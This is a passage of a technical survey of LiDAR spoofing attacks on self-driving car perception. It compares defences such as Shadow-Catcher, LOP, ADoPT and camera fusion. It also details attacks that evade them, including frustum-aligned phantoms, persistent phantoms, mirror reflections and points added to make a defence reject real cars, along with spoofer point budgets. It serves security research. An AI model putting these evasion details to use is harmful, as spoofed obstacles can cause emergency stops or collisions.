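where α controls how quickly the weight falls. The shadow's score is the average weight w̄, rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

score = (w̄ − m) / (1 − m), with m = 2^(−2/α).

A score above 0.2 counts as suspicious. If α were 0.5, for example, a single point halfway along the shadow and halfway to its side would score exactly 0.2. Points spread evenly over the region would score about 0.25, and road points behind a phantom would score higher because they are densest near the sensor.

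Because the score is an average, it does not depend on the number of points. One stray point directly behind a real car is enough to make the car suspicious. Shadow-Catcher therefore counts the clusters of points in suspicious shadows as a second check. Of the genuine shadows, 86% had no clusters, compared with 4% of the phantoms' shadows. A small classifier that uses the number and density of clusters told the two apart with 96% accuracy.

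The second stage also protects against an attacker who adds points to a real car's shadow to make the system reject the car. Hau's team calculated that this would take at least 200 points. The calculation starts from a shadow with no clusters, so an attacker might need fewer points for the 14% of genuine shadows that already contain some.

### How well the shadow check works

To test Shadow-Catcher, Hau's team copied cars, pedestrians and cyclists from KITTI and reduced each to at most 200 points within 10°. They placed each type of object in 200 scans, 5 to 8 m ahead. The first stage flagged 94% of these phantoms and 6.9% of the real objects. KITTI scans contain about five labelled objects each, so the first stage flags one real object in roughly every three scans, before the second stage clears any of them.

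The team considers this accuracy comparable to CARLO's, but Shadow-Catcher was tested with boxes taken from KITTI's labels and the known positions of the phantoms, whereas CARLO had to use boxes from a detector. Badly placed boxes caused most of CARLO's failures, and they would also put Shadow-Catcher's search region in the wrong place.

Shadow-Catcher has a clearer advantage with pedestrians, whose boxes are too small for CARLO's tests to work well. A pedestrian's shadow is many metres long, so Shadow-Catcher has much more space to search for points that should not be there.

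Shadow-Catcher is also fast, taking about 4 ms for a real car and 20 ms for a phantom one. Hau's team claims a speed-up of 2.17 times over CARLO, but this compares Shadow-Catcher's worst case for a phantom car, 47 ms, with the 100 ms of CARLO's slow test. CARLO needs that test for only a few boxes and averages 8.5 ms per vehicle.

*Exorcising ''Wraith''* reports a much less favourable result. With the recommended threshold of 0.2, its version of Shadow-Catcher lowered the average precision (AP) of PointPillars on unattacked scans from 72.34 to 50.58. With a threshold of 0.4, AP was 77.41. A threshold chosen with perfect boxes may well be too strict for a detector's imperfect ones. However, the paper describes Shadow-Catcher as scoring points inside the object's box rather than behind it, so the version it tested may not match the original.

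The shadow check can miss a phantom if the region behind it is already empty because the road there returns no points. It can also flag a real object if a larger one behind it returns points from inside the predicted shadow.

Its range is limited too, because a dense enough phantom has an empty region behind it, like a real object. Hau's team calculated the average number of points per object in KITTI:

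| Distance | Car | Pedestrian | Cyclist |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5–10 m | 2,040 | 455 | 651 |
| 10–15 m | 865 | 207 | 263 |
| 15–20 m | 405 | 99 | 125 |
| 20–25 m | 208 | 62 | 78 |

An attacker with 200 points can match the point count of an average pedestrian at 10 to 15 m and of an average car at 20 to 25 m. The Shadow-Catcher team therefore puts the defence's effective range at 10 m, and concedes that no defence of this kind would work against an attacker who can match the sensor's point density.

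### Shadows without objects

An empty region can also cause a false detection without any injected points. In *Invisible but Detected*, Kobayashi, Nomoto and colleagues (2025) placed a flat mirror sheet on the road, which reflected the sensor's beams away and left a hole in the point cloud. Detectors reported a car there.

KITTI's labels may explain this. The annotators could see camera images, so they also labelled cars that the LiDAR had barely recorded. Of 28,242 labelled cars, 332 have no points and 2,820 have ten or fewer. A network trained on these examples may learn to treat a car-sized gap as evidence of a car. The Waymo Open Dataset excludes objects with no points but keeps those with only a few.

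In simulation, PointPillars detected the phantom in nearly every scan when the sheet was 11 to 21 m away. SECOND-IoU, which divides space into voxels, did so at 8 to 23 m. PointRCNN never detected it, which fits its design, since it proposes boxes only from object points and there were none here. On a real road at 10 m, the attack worked in 100% of scans against PointPillars and 98% against SECOND-IoU.

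Kobayashi and colleagues used a confidence threshold of only 0.1, the default in their software. Some of these phantoms might disappear at a higher threshold, such as the 0.5 that *Exorcising ''Wraith''* uses for PointPillars.

Shadow-Catcher has a reasonable chance of catching such a phantom. It searches behind the detected box, and the hole is only about as long as a car. If the box covers the whole hole, ordinary road points begin directly behind the box, where Shadow-Catcher gives them the most weight. But if the detector places the box too close to the sensor, part of the hole falls in the search region and lowers the score. These predictions follow from the geometry and need testing.

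The attack is a bigger problem for a defence that uses shadows in the opposite way. *Using 3D Shadows to Detect Object Hiding Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2022) proposes finding vehicles that an attacker has hidden from the detector by searching for shadows with no detected object in front of them. A mirror sheet produces this pattern, so the defence could report an obstacle on an empty road.

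A defence can check more directly whether the box contains enough points for a car. Kobayashi and colleagues also propose their own defence, BBValidator, and report that it stopped every attack while the detector stayed accurate.

### Point density and distance

A fixed minimum point count for each distance, based on the table of averages, would remove some phantoms but also some real cars. At 8 m, where the average is 2,040 points, it would delete a phantom with 60 points, but also a real car that returns only 60 because a parked van hides most of it.

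*Exorcising "Wraith"* compares 1,000 real cars with 1,000 phantoms. The point density of the real cars fell with distance, while the density of the phantoms was unrelated to distance. Their densities overlapped at short distances, mainly because some real cars were occluded. Qifan Xiao's team at Fudan University therefore trained a network, called a local objectness predictor (LOP), to judge density.

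LOP judges a detected object in parts:

1. It divides the ground into pillars 1 m square.
2. For each pillar that overlaps the detected box, it takes up to 1,024 points and describes each with seven numbers: its coordinates, intensity, distance from the sensor, and offset from the pillar's centre in two directions.
3. A network decides whether the pillar contains part of a real object.
4. If the share of pillars judged real is no higher than a limit of 0.5 or 0.6, LOP deletes the box.

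A car's box overlaps roughly 8 to 15 pillars. With ten pillars and a limit of 0.5, LOP keeps the car only if at least six pass.

LOP has no explicit rule for how many points an object should have at each distance. It receives the points and their distance, and has to learn the relation from ordinary training scans. Xiao's team labelled every pillar that overlapped a real object as positive and used the others as negative examples, none of which contained phantoms.

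PointPillars also receives distance but didn't learn this relation. One likely reason LOP succeeds is that a pillar 1 m wide is too small to show the outline of a whole car, which is what leads a detector to classify a phantom as a car. A phantom's pillars also contain road points that a real car would have blocked, so LOP may partly be detecting the same free space as CARLO. Xiao's team reports that a preliminary version without the distance input was much less effective, which suggests that LOP does use distance, but they give no figures for that version.

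### Results for the density check

Xiao's team tested LOP on PointPillars, PointRCNN and PV-RCNN, placing phantoms 5 to 10 m ahead and using no more than 200 points. They used three attacks: Sun and colleagues' copied cars, a variant of Adv-LiDAR, and a small, specially shaped object that makes a detector draw an oversized box around it.

LOP removed at least 70% of the phantoms in most cases, while the best earlier defence removed less than 30% for a similar loss of accuracy. The earlier defences did much worse than their developers had reported, partly because CARLO and Shadow-Catcher were not built for two of the attacks, and partly because the team tested simplified versions. LOP also slightly improved accuracy on unattacked scans, raising the AP of PointPillars from 72.34 to between 72.73 and 73.63.

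The adaptive test of LOP was more demanding than those of CARLO and SVF. The attacker knew LOP's parameters and optimised the points to fool both the detector and LOP. Against PointPillars, the attack succeeded about 45% of the time without LOP and 13% to 22% of the time with it, depending on the version. LOP therefore stopped between half and three quarters of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. The results for PointRCNN and PV-RCNN are less informative, because the attack succeeded less than 13% of the time even without a defence.

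The team also added LOP to version 6.0 of Apollo and ran it in a driving simulator. The attack success rate fell from 54% to zero, and the check added about 9 ms per scan. A slower version that examined every pillar in the scan took more than a second. In a separate test of 15 drives with phantoms, Apollo braked sharply in two drives without LOP and in none with it. This difference is too small to show that LOP prevented the braking. Each drive used a trace that had fooled a detector in at least one scan, yet 13 had no sharp braking even without LOP, so a brief false detection evidently doesn't always make the car brake sharply.

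LOP's results are less certain for distant vehicles, which have few points whether they are real or false. Xiao's team argues that this matters little because the system can correct its mistakes as the vehicle approaches. As with the shadow check, an attacker who can inject enough points to match a real car's density removes the evidence LOP depends on.

Mirror sheets raise a different problem for the faster version of LOP, which examines only pillars that contain points. If a box covered an empty patch of road, LOP would have no pillars to use in its vote, so developers would need a separate rule for such boxes.

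### Comparing an object with its past

A real car 8 m ahead was almost always nearby a tenth of a second earlier, but a phantom can appear suddenly. *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (You, Hau and Demetriou, 2021) presents a check based on this difference, called 3D-TC2. It uses MotionNet, an existing network, to predict from the previous 20 scans what should be in each cell of an overhead map. 3D-TC2 lays the detector's boxes over this map and finds the most common label in each box. If the detector reports a car but most of the cells in its box are background, the system raises an alarm.

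The test used 362 scans from nuScenes, with one phantom about 8 m ahead in each. 3D-TC2 caught more than 98% of the phantom cars that fooled either detector, PointPillars or SECOND. It caught only 57% of the phantom pedestrians that fooled PointPillars and 47% of those that fooled SECOND.

The figure for cyclists with PointPillars was 95%, but in unattacked scans MotionNet correctly labeled only 1.2% of the cells in nearby cyclists' boxes. A check based on these labels will reject nearly all false cyclists, and probably most real ones too.

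3D-TC2 can reportedly process 41 scans a second. This is an estimate of the complete system's speed, because it combines the team's own measurements with published running times for the networks.

Cho and colleagues developed ADoPT to avoid the dependence on boxes. It compares the points themselves, using a technique called scene flow, which estimates how far each point has moved between two scans. ADoPT fits a small neural network to each new pair of scans by minimising

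L = L_match + 2 L_coherence.

The first term is small when the moved points of the earlier scan lie close to the points of the later one. The second keeps each object in one piece:

L_coherence = (1/N²) Σ M_ij ‖f_i − f_j‖²

Here f_i is the estimated movement of point i, N is the number of points in clusters, and M_ij is 1 if points i and j belong to the same cluster and 0 otherwise. The second term matters during an attack because the phantom's points have no earlier counterparts. With only the first term, the fit would pull points from real objects towards the phantom, giving the phantom a false history of movement.

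ADoPT uses these movements to update ten earlier scans and merges them with the new scan. It groups the merged points into clusters and discards every cluster that contains at least one earlier point. Any clusters that remain have no match in the earlier scans, and ADoPT raises an alarm if they exceed a threshold.

Cho and colleagues compared the two checks on nuScenes, with dense phantoms of up to 200 points and sparse ones of up to 64. The table shows the percentage of scans with an alarm:

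| Scans | 3D-TC2 with PointPillars | 3D-TC2 with SECOND | ADoPT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unattacked, dense test | 20.7 | 19.6 | 4.5 |
| Dense car | 98.6 | 98.3 | 97.2 |
| Dense cyclist | 95.0 | 45.8 | 98.3 |
| Dense pedestrian | 56.9 | 47.5 | 95.2 |
| Unattacked, sparse test | 16.6 | 16.3 | 9.3 |
| Sparse car | 53.5 | 84.2 | 85.4 |

ADoPT is clearly better with small objects and raises fewer false alarms. But the table overstates how well it would work in use, because Cho and colleagues chose different clustering settings for the dense and sparse attacks, and a vehicle can't know which attack to expect. If the vehicle ran both settings, false alarms could affect up to 14% of scans. Even a 4.5% rate means a false alarm about every two seconds at ten scans a second, which is too many for a car that brakes at each one.

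ADoPT's slowness is a bigger obstacle. It takes 2.1 seconds to process a scan, and a car at 50 km/h travels 29 m in that time, well past a phantom 8 m ahead. A faster version takes 0.7 seconds, during which the car travels 10 m, and keeps about 87% of the original accuracy.

ADoPT also fails when a phantom touches a real object, because the two form one cluster and the real object appears in earlier frames. Cho and colleagues consider this mostly harmless, since the vehicle has to avoid the real object anyway. That is true when a phantom overlaps a car in the same lane, but a phantom attached to a parked car could extend into a clear lane.

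### Phantoms that persist and move plausibly

Both motion checks were tested only on phantoms that appeared in a single scan, after a series of clean scans. A phantom that lasts longer builds up its own history, and its motion can be simple. If the victim is waiting at a red light, a phantom that stays still looks like a stationary car, and if the victim is moving, one that stays 8 m ahead looks like a car travelling at the same speed.

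If the phantom persisted across scans, MotionNet in 3D-TC2 would receive earlier scans that already contained it. MotionNet would probably predict a vehicle at the phantom's location, and the detector's box would match the prediction. nuScenes scans are about a twentieth of a second apart, so after one second all 20 scans in the history would include the phantom. The check could still catch the phantom when it first appeared. You and colleagues left such attacks to future work, although they noted that other researchers had already shown how to track a moving vehicle and keep spoofing its sensor.

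ADoPT would be even easier to satisfy, because it needs only a single earlier point to accept a whole cluster as real. Cho and colleagues suggest removing a phantom's points as soon as ADoPT detects them, before they enter the history. This works only if the system detects the phantom in every scan. At the 85.4% detection rate for sparse cars, the chance of at least one miss in five scans is 55%, if misses are independent. After one miss, the phantom has a history and can pass in later scans. ADoPT's processing time makes this worse, because about 20 more scans arrive during the 2.1 seconds it needs for the first one.

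An attacker could also make the phantom approach from a distance, as a real car would, so that it doesn't suddenly appear nearby. With 200 points, the phantom could match a real car at 20 to 25 m, but it would fail the density and shadow checks within 10 m. The motion and density checks therefore complement each other, though nobody appears to have tested them together against a moving phantom.

Mirrors avoid the limit on points altogether. Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues (2026), in *MirrorGuard*, study upright mirrors at the roadside that reflect the sensor's own beams onto a real vehicle. The sensor assumes that light travels in a straight line, so it places a copy of that vehicle behind the mirror. If q is a point on the real vehicle, m₀ a point on the mirror and n the direction perpendicular to its surface, the copy appears at

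q′ = q − 2((q − m₀) · n) n.

The formula does not include the sensor's position, so the copy of a parked car stays in one place as the victim approaches, as a real parked car would. The beams come from the sensor and reflect off a real vehicle, so the copy also has realistic point density and a realistic shadow, at least in the part visible through the mirror. Bouferroum and colleagues conclude that current spoofing defences can't distinguish these phantoms from real objects, and the geometry supports that conclusion.

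Their own defence, MirrorGuard, searches for the mirror instead. It finds large flat surfaces and looks for points that seem to lie behind them, which an opaque surface would hide. It then checks whether these points are darker than their surroundings, because light loses strength at the mirror on the way out and again on the way back, and confirms the result over several scans. In nine recordings of real attacks, MirrorGuard removed 96% of the phantom's points and kept 99.99% of other points, taking an average of 59 ms per scan. It covers only flat, stationary mirrors.

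## Camera fusion and a retest of the defences

All the defences so far use LiDAR data alone, but most self-driving cars also have cameras. If an attacker places a phantom car on an empty road, the camera image still shows an empty road. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* measures how much protection a camera gives. Spencer Hallyburton's team at Duke University compared three LiDAR-only detectors with five systems that combine camera and LiDAR data (sensor fusion). The team then designed a new attack to get past fusion and retested CARLO, SVF and Shadow-Catcher.

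### What a camera adds

The five fusion systems combine the sensors at different stages:

- Frustum PointNet and Frustum ConvNet first find cars in the image, then search for each one only among the LiDAR points in the same directions.
- AVOD and EPNet merge image features with LiDAR features inside one network before reporting any cars.
- Apollo runs a separate detector on each sensor and combines the results when it tracks objects over time.

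The Duke team first repeated the attack of Sun and colleagues, copying the LiDAR points of partly hidden cars to a clear spot 5 to 8 m ahead. All three LiDAR-only detectors (PointPillars, PointRCNN and PIXOR) detected most of the fake cars that had 60 or more points. The attack success rate (ASR) was generally below 5% on Frustum PointNet, Frustum ConvNet and AVOD, which also use camera images, and below 1% on some systems. The two Frustum networks have an advantage because they only search for cars where the image shows one.

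EPNet remained vulnerable, which the Duke team attributes to its high error rate. Nearly 40% of its car detections in unattacked KITTI scans are false, 2.2 times as many as AVOD produces. EPNet may also have learned to rely mostly on LiDAR, much as MVF relied on its 3D features and made little use of the front view. These systems date from 2018 to 2020, and Zhang and colleagues have since tested a newer fusion detector with phantoms at random positions 15 to 20 m ahead.

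Apollo also shows that adding a camera doesn't guarantee protection. In *What Would Trojans Do?*, Hallyburton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) put a phantom in a clear lane in a driving simulator, and the camera-LiDAR version of Apollo 7.0 made an emergency stop. Their attacker was stronger than a roadside spoofer, because malicious code in the sensor could change the distance of any point. But the camera images contained no more evidence of a car than they would in a spoofing attack.

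Hallyburton and colleagues found a similar imbalance in EagerMOT, a published tracker that combines the two sensors. Random errors of about 100 pixels in the camera's boxes barely affected its tracking, but errors of about half a metre in the LiDAR boxes made it much worse. A camera therefore stops a simple phantom only if the system can reject LiDAR detections that have no match in the image. But such a system would also ignore real cars that the camera misses in the dark.

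### Phantoms in line with a real car

The Duke team's new attack, the frustum attack, places spoofed points in the same direction as a real car but nearer or farther away. It works because a single camera measures direction much better than distance. With the camera at the origin, Z pointing forward and a focal length f, a point (X, Y, Z) appears in the image at

u = fX/Z, v = fY/Z.

Multiplying X, Y and Z by the same number leaves u and v unchanged. The image of a car at 25 m therefore also matches LiDAR points at 32 m along the same lines of sight.

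Apparent size gives the camera some information about distance. A car 1.8 m wide at 25 m appears as wide in the image as one 2.3 m wide at 32 m, but 2.3 m is wider than most cars. A fusion network could learn to detect such an implausible width, but a system that only checks whether the LiDAR points fall inside the image box will not.

A phantom behind a real car also satisfies the inter-occlusion rule that the simple phantom breaks, because the real car is between it and the sensor. In the front view, its points appear beside those of the nearer car, as they would for a real half-hidden car. The real car also blocks most of the beams heading for the phantom's box, so CARLO finds few points behind the box.

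The phantom still breaks a physical rule because its points are in the real car's shadow, where beams shouldn't reach, so the real car looks partly transparent. A phantom in front of the real car has a different problem, since nothing occludes it and the beams that pass through it hit the real car behind.

### Results across the detectors

The Duke team ran its large-scale test on every system except Apollo. The team targeted every vehicle in KITTI's validation scans that a detector had found without an attack. For each target, it tried phantoms of 2 to 200 points, from 10 m in front of the car to 30 m behind it. This produced more than 75 million attacked cases.

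The team called a car "attackable" if at least one combination of point count and distance produced a phantom. Nearly all cars 15 to 60 m away were attackable on every detector, though the share dipped for Frustum ConvNet between 40 and 60 m. This measure gives the attacker's best case, because an attacker would not know in advance which combination works. The smallest successful phantom averaged fewer than 20 points for nearly all detectors.

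Success was generally higher when the real car was farther away. It was low when the phantom was very close to the real car, because the detector merged the two into one detection.

The attack could also hide real cars. At 35 m, a suitable phantom hid about half of the real cars from every detector except EPNet. Frustum PointNet is especially vulnerable because it reports only one object for each box in the image, so it misses the real car if it detects the phantom. In one example, a real car 25 m away had 238 points. The team scattered 20 spoofed points about 7 m behind it, and Frustum PointNet reported the car at the spoofed location instead.

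Those 20 points were in a random pattern. The team found that random patterns worked about as well as points copied from occluded cars, whereas none of Cao and colleagues' random patterns had fooled Apollo 2.5. At most part of the explanation is that in a fusion system the image already indicates a car in that direction, so the points may only need to supply a distance. The team reports similar results for the other detectors, including those without a camera. The comparison also used the best-case measure, which could hide a difference in ordinary success rates.

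### Effects on tracking and driving

A self-driving car doesn't normally act on a single detection. It uses a tracker, commonly a Kalman filter, to predict where each object will be next and reject detections that are too far from the prediction. The Duke team's tracker accepted a detection if

zᵀQ⁻¹z ≤ τ,

where z is the difference between the detected and predicted positions, Q describes how large that difference usually is, and τ is set so that 99% of genuine detections pass. For three coordinates, τ is 11.3. If the usual error were 1 m along each axis, the tracker would accept a jump of up to 3.4 m. An attacker can therefore move a phantom a long way in small steps.

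The team tested this in two scenes with Frustum PointNet. At a simulated junction, it injected ten phantoms over two seconds in line with a car 35 m away, changing their distance so that the car seemed to accelerate towards the victim. The tracker accepted eight of them and predicted a collision in just over a second.

In the other scene, two cars were travelling at 25 m/s on a motorway. Five phantoms of 60 points, injected over one second, made the car in front appear to pull away. Adaptive cruise control would then speed up the car behind, closing a gap that had not widened. Because the team chose both scenes, the results show that the attack can deceive a tracker but not how often it would.

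The Duke team tested Apollo separately in a simulator, placing the phantom between the victim and a real car ahead. Apollo treated the phantom as a new, nearer object and made an emergency stop in its lane. The team also used physical equipment to inject points behind a real car and move the points towards and away from the car. The spoofer and the victim's sensor were both stationary, so this experiment did not test how difficult it is to aim at a moving vehicle.

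### CARLO, SVF and Shadow-Catcher retested

The Duke team rebuilt the three defences because their code was not available. Against simple phantoms 5 to 8 m ahead, CARLO and SVF both greatly reduced the ASR, as Sun and colleagues had found. This confirmation is useful because defences often perform worse when other researchers test them.

Shadow-Catcher did perform worse. The Duke team gives several reasons, including that Hau's team had tuned the defence's settings on the test data and used labelled boxes instead of boxes from a detector.

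CARLO worked only in the front-near zone. The share of points behind the box (g) falls as a phantom moves away. The following estimates use the earlier approximation g ≈ 1 − N/M, for N spoofed points and M beams:

| Distance | Beams crossing the rear | g with 60 points | g with 200 points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 m | 1,900 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| 16 m | 480 | 0.88 | 0.58 |
| 24 m | 220 | 0.73 | 0.09 |
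| 30 m | 135 | 0.56 | 0 |

Even a real car with a badly placed box has a g of only about 0.2, so at 30 m a 60-point phantom should still be suspicious, but a 200-point one should not.

That fits CARLO's near-random performance against 200-point phantoms at 30 m, but CARLO did worse against smaller phantoms than the estimate suggests. At 30 m, it barely reduced the ASR across the range of point counts. Badly placed boxes may be the reason, because only about seven rows of beams cross a car's rear at that distance.

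The team then tested the defences against the frustum attack. For each defence it used nearly 25,000 attacks, with phantoms of 10, 60, 100 or 200 points. The number of points made little difference, so the team combined the results. The table gives the percentage of attacks that still succeeded with each defence, and the percentage of real objects that Shadow-Catcher wrongly rejected:

| Detector | Attacks past CARLO | Attacks past Shadow-Catcher | Real objects rejected by Shadow-Catcher |
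| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PointPillars | 100 | 91.0 | 68.0 |
| Frustum PointNet | 99.8 | 57.8 | 96.9 |
| Frustum ConvNet | 100 | 80.7 | 70.3 |
| AVOD | 100 | 84.9 | 72.9 |
| EPNet | 99.9 | 90.5 | 64.4 |

SVF requires retraining, so the team tested it only with PointPillars, where 90.3% of the attacks still succeeded.

All the phantoms in this test were 5 to 16 m behind a real car, which shields them from CARLO. CARLO would probably still catch a phantom in front of a real car, because the beams that pass through the phantom land on the real car. It may therefore still stop the kind of phantom that made Apollo brake, but it offers almost no protection against one that makes the car ahead seem farther away.

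The Duke team also considered LIFE, a published defence that compares LiDAR data with stereo camera images. The team didn't run LIFE but argued that it would fail because it compares the sensors mainly in the image plane, where the phantom and the real car line up. LIFE's developers had reported that it often misses false points behind or very near real objects.

### Making a defence reject real cars

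CARLO deletes a box when too many points are behind it, so an attacker can add points behind a real car to make CARLO delete that car's box. The points don't need to resemble anything. With 200 random points, the Duke team made CARLO reject around 40% of real cars 50 m away.

The attack depends strongly on distance. At 8 m, moving 200 of a car's 1,900 points behind it would raise g from 0.03 to only about 0.13, still within the range for real cars. At 50 m, only about 50 beams cross the car's rear, so a few dozen false points can outnumber the real ones.

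The 40% figure may be too high for the same reason. If the sensor records only one point per beam, an attacker can't add 200 points behind such a car and keep the car's own 50. Each false point would have to replace a real one, and the detector might then miss the car before CARLO had anything to check, which would be equally dangerous but not caused by CARLO.

Shadow-Catcher rejected 64% to 97% of real objects, probably for two reasons. Its predicted shadows were inaccurate even in the test with simple phantoms, and the frustum attack adds points to a real car's shadow, where Shadow-Catcher treats them as suspicious. The Duke team didn't separate the effects of the two.

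Neither defence can help when the detector misses the real car. *Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack* (You, Xu and Demetriou, 2026) studies attacks that hide real cars by moving or removing their points (a "frustum" here is a narrow slice of the LiDAR's view). It explains that checks such as CARLO and Shadow-Catcher need a detected box, which a hidden car may not have. The paper's own version of a defence that looks for shadows without objects raised false alarms in 61% of 7,481 unattacked KITTI scenes, mostly because it mistook naturally sparse areas for shadows.

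### Stereo cameras and separate tracking

In Pratt School of Engineering's *WARNING* (2022), a news article from Duke, the team suggests using stereo cameras to check the LiDAR's distances. Two cameras a distance B apart see the same car at slightly different positions in their images. If the difference is d pixels and f is the focal length in pixels, the car's distance is

Z = fB/d.

With cameras 0.5 m apart and a focal length of 700 pixels, a car's position differs between the two images by 14 pixels at 25 m and by about 11 pixels at 32 m. A one-pixel error at 25 m changes the estimated distance by about 1.8 m, so the cameras could detect a 7 m shift. At 60 m, the same error changes the estimate by about 10 m and could hide the shift.

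Hallyburton notes that nobody had sufficiently validated software to decide whether the two sensors agree, or what the car should do if they don't. Full coverage would also need several pairs of cameras around the vehicle. Miroslav Pajic, who leads the Duke laboratory, suggests that nearby cars could also share data, since a physical attack is unlikely to affect many of them at once. He sees little risk of someone attacking passing cars on a motorway with lasers, but a much higher risk for military vehicles.

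Hallyburton and colleagues later built and tested two defences that use ordinary cameras. The first keeps a separate score for each sensor on every tracked object. A score rises when the sensor detects the object. When it doesn't, the score changes by

ΔL = log(1 − P),

where P is the probability that the sensor would detect a real object. If P is 0.9, each miss lowers the camera's score by 2.3. In a tracker with one combined score, a gain of 3 from the LiDAR would outweigh that loss, and a phantom would become more credible with every scan. With separate scores, the gap grows by 5.3 per scan until it triggers an alarm.

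This monitor reduced the success rate of simple phantom attacks to below 20%. It failed against the frustum attack because the camera kept detecting the real car and the tracker counted those detections as support for the phantom.

The second defence uses a single camera image to estimate each car's distance from clues such as its apparent size. It tracks objects separately with the camera and the LiDAR, then compares their 3D positions. On 36 KITTI scenes and 135 nuScenes scenes, it kept the rate of safety-critical incidents below 5% for all five attacks tested, including a version of the frustum attack.

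But when the sensors disagree, this system cannot distinguish a false car that an attacker has added from a real one that an attacker has moved. It removes the car in both cases, so an attacker can still make a real car disappear. Even without an attack, it missed somewhat more real cars than the other designs.

An attacker who can also fool the camera could make both sensors register the same false car. In *Cross-Modal Phantom*, Khan and Hasan (2026) simulated this by adding matching image patches and LiDAR points to 400 KITTI scenes, 20 to 40 m ahead of the vehicle. The detector reported 88% of the false cars and 83% of the false pedestrians. But the system they used was based on PointPillars, which accepts many phantoms from LiDAR data alone, and they didn't run the test without the image patches, so the results don't show whether the false images contributed anything. Repeating the attack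 on Frustum PointNet would be more informative, because that system searches for a car only where the image shows one.

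## Spoofing hardware and defences in the sensor

Most of the attacks described so far assume that the attacker can add at most 200 points to a scan, the number Sun and colleagues achieved in 2020. Spoofing equipment has improved greatly since then, and an attacker who can inject thousands of points no longer needs to copy a distant or half-hidden car. However, many newer sensors make it much harder to put a false point in a chosen place.

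### Growth of the point budget

In 2015 researchers injected about 200 points by capturing a sensor's pulses and sending them back. The phantoms in this relay attack can't be nearer to the sensor than the attacker is, because the attacker can't reply before the pulse arrives. To place a phantom nearer, the attacker has to predict when the sensor will fire. Shin's group did this in 2017 but injected only 10 points, according to *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (2023), a study of nine sensors led by Takami Sato. Sato's study reports a limit of 4,200 points for *PLA-LiDAR*, a 2023 study of physical laser attacks, and its own spoofer injected more than 6,000.

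Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *PhantomLiDAR*, used electromagnetic interference instead of light. The interference enters the sensor's receiving circuit and makes it register false echoes. They injected over 16,000 points. All of these figures are weak evidence of how well the attacks would work in traffic, where the attacker has to keep hitting a small moving target. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, hit a target moving at road speed, spoofing at least 1,000 points.

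| Attack | Points per scan | Conditions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shin's group, 2017 | 10 | Stationary sensor, up to 5 m away |
| Cao and colleagues, 2019 | 60 | Stationary sensor indoors |
| Sun and colleagues, 2020 | 200 | Stationary sensor in a laboratory, up to 5 m away |
| *PLA-LiDAR*, 2023 | 4,200 | Up to 15 m away; one test with attacker and target moving side by side |
| *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, 2023 | 6,100–6,600 indoors, 6,500–7,950 outdoors | Stationary sensor, 2 to 10 m away |
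| Jin and colleagues, 2024 | Over 16,000 | Simulated and real-world tests on five sensors, with feasibility tests in motion |
| Sato and colleagues, 2025 | At least 1,000 | Vehicle driving at 60 km/h |

The 16,000-point result is for one model, Velodyne's 16-beam VLP-16, and should not be taken as a result against a moving car. Jin and colleagues describe it as five times as many points as the best laser attack, which injected fewer than 3,000 at the same rotation speed. It would be two to three times the 6,000 to 8,000 points in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*. Rotation speed affects the comparison because a sensor that fires at a constant rate records twice as many points per turn when it turns half as fast.

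Daylight offers little protection against spoofing. In the earlier removal attack of *You Can't See Me*, the point count fell from 4,000 indoors to 1,800 or fewer outdoors, and its developers attributed the drop to daylight. *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* reports more points outdoors than indoors. It attributes the gain to the lack of walls, whose genuine echoes compete with the false ones, and suggests that the earlier attack did worse outdoors because its laser beam had spread too much.

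### What a dense phantom leaves to find

CARLO, SVF and Shadow-Catcher all rely on the gaps left in a phantom when an attacker can spoof only a small number of points. An attacker who overrides nearly every beam that crosses a car's outline creates a dense phantom with almost no gaps. In the VLP-16 tests, the spoofer overrode between 87% and 99% of the points in a sector at least 82° wide, while a car 8 m ahead spans only about 15°. The spoofer could fake about four times the 1,500 points that Sun and colleagues gave as CARLO's limit. *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* concludes that the assumption behind all three defences no longer holds for the VLP-16.

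The number of points needed also depends on the sensor. The test results imply that the VLP-16 recorded about 80 points per degree, or five columns of 16, so its horizontal step was 0.2°. With a vertical step of 2°, it would record only about 350 points from the rear of a car 8 m away. Even the number of points an attacker could spoof in 2020 would cover more than half of that rear. The share of points behind the box, which CARLO measures, would be about 0.43, compared with 0.89 on a 64-beam sensor. Sun and colleagues tested CARLO only on 64-beam scans, so their results probably overstate how well it would protect a vehicle with the sparser sensor.

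Even a dense phantom might show signs of the attack. The improved spoofer misplaced points by about 10 cm within a scan, and a point's position varied by about 35 cm from one scan to the next. At ten scans a second, a 35 cm jump looks like movement at 3.5 m/s. A defence could therefore look for surfaces that are too rough or cars that jitter, although a tracker might smooth the jitter and better electronics might reduce it.

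### Random pulse timing

To place a phantom at a chosen distance, an attacker must know when the sensor fires. If the sensor varies that moment at random, the attacker's error in time becomes an error in distance:

σ_d = c · σ_t / 2

Here σ_t is the spread of the firing times and c is the speed of light. A spread of 10 nanoseconds scatters the spoofed points over about 1.5 m along the beam, and 50 nanoseconds scatters them over 7.5 m. The sensor's own range measurements stay accurate because it records when it fired each pulse.

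Manufacturers introduced random timing and pulse fingerprinting to stop neighbouring LiDARs from interfering with each other, not to stop attackers. A sensor with pulse fingerprinting sends a recognisable pattern, such as two pulses with a varying gap between them, and accepts only echoes with the same pattern.

*LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* measured how many points a spoofer could inject into seven sensors:

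| Sensor | Relevant feature | Most points injected | Share of targeted points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VLP-16 | None | 6,523 | 98.5% |
| VLP-32c | Fires two beams at once | 9,711 | 82.9% |
| Horizon | Random timing | 19,182 | 79.9% |
| Helios | Random timing | 3,203 | 19.4% |
| RealSense L515 | Random timing | 321 | 0.1% |
| OS1-32 | Random timing | 28 | 43.8% |
| XT32 | Fingerprinting | 113 | 2.1% |

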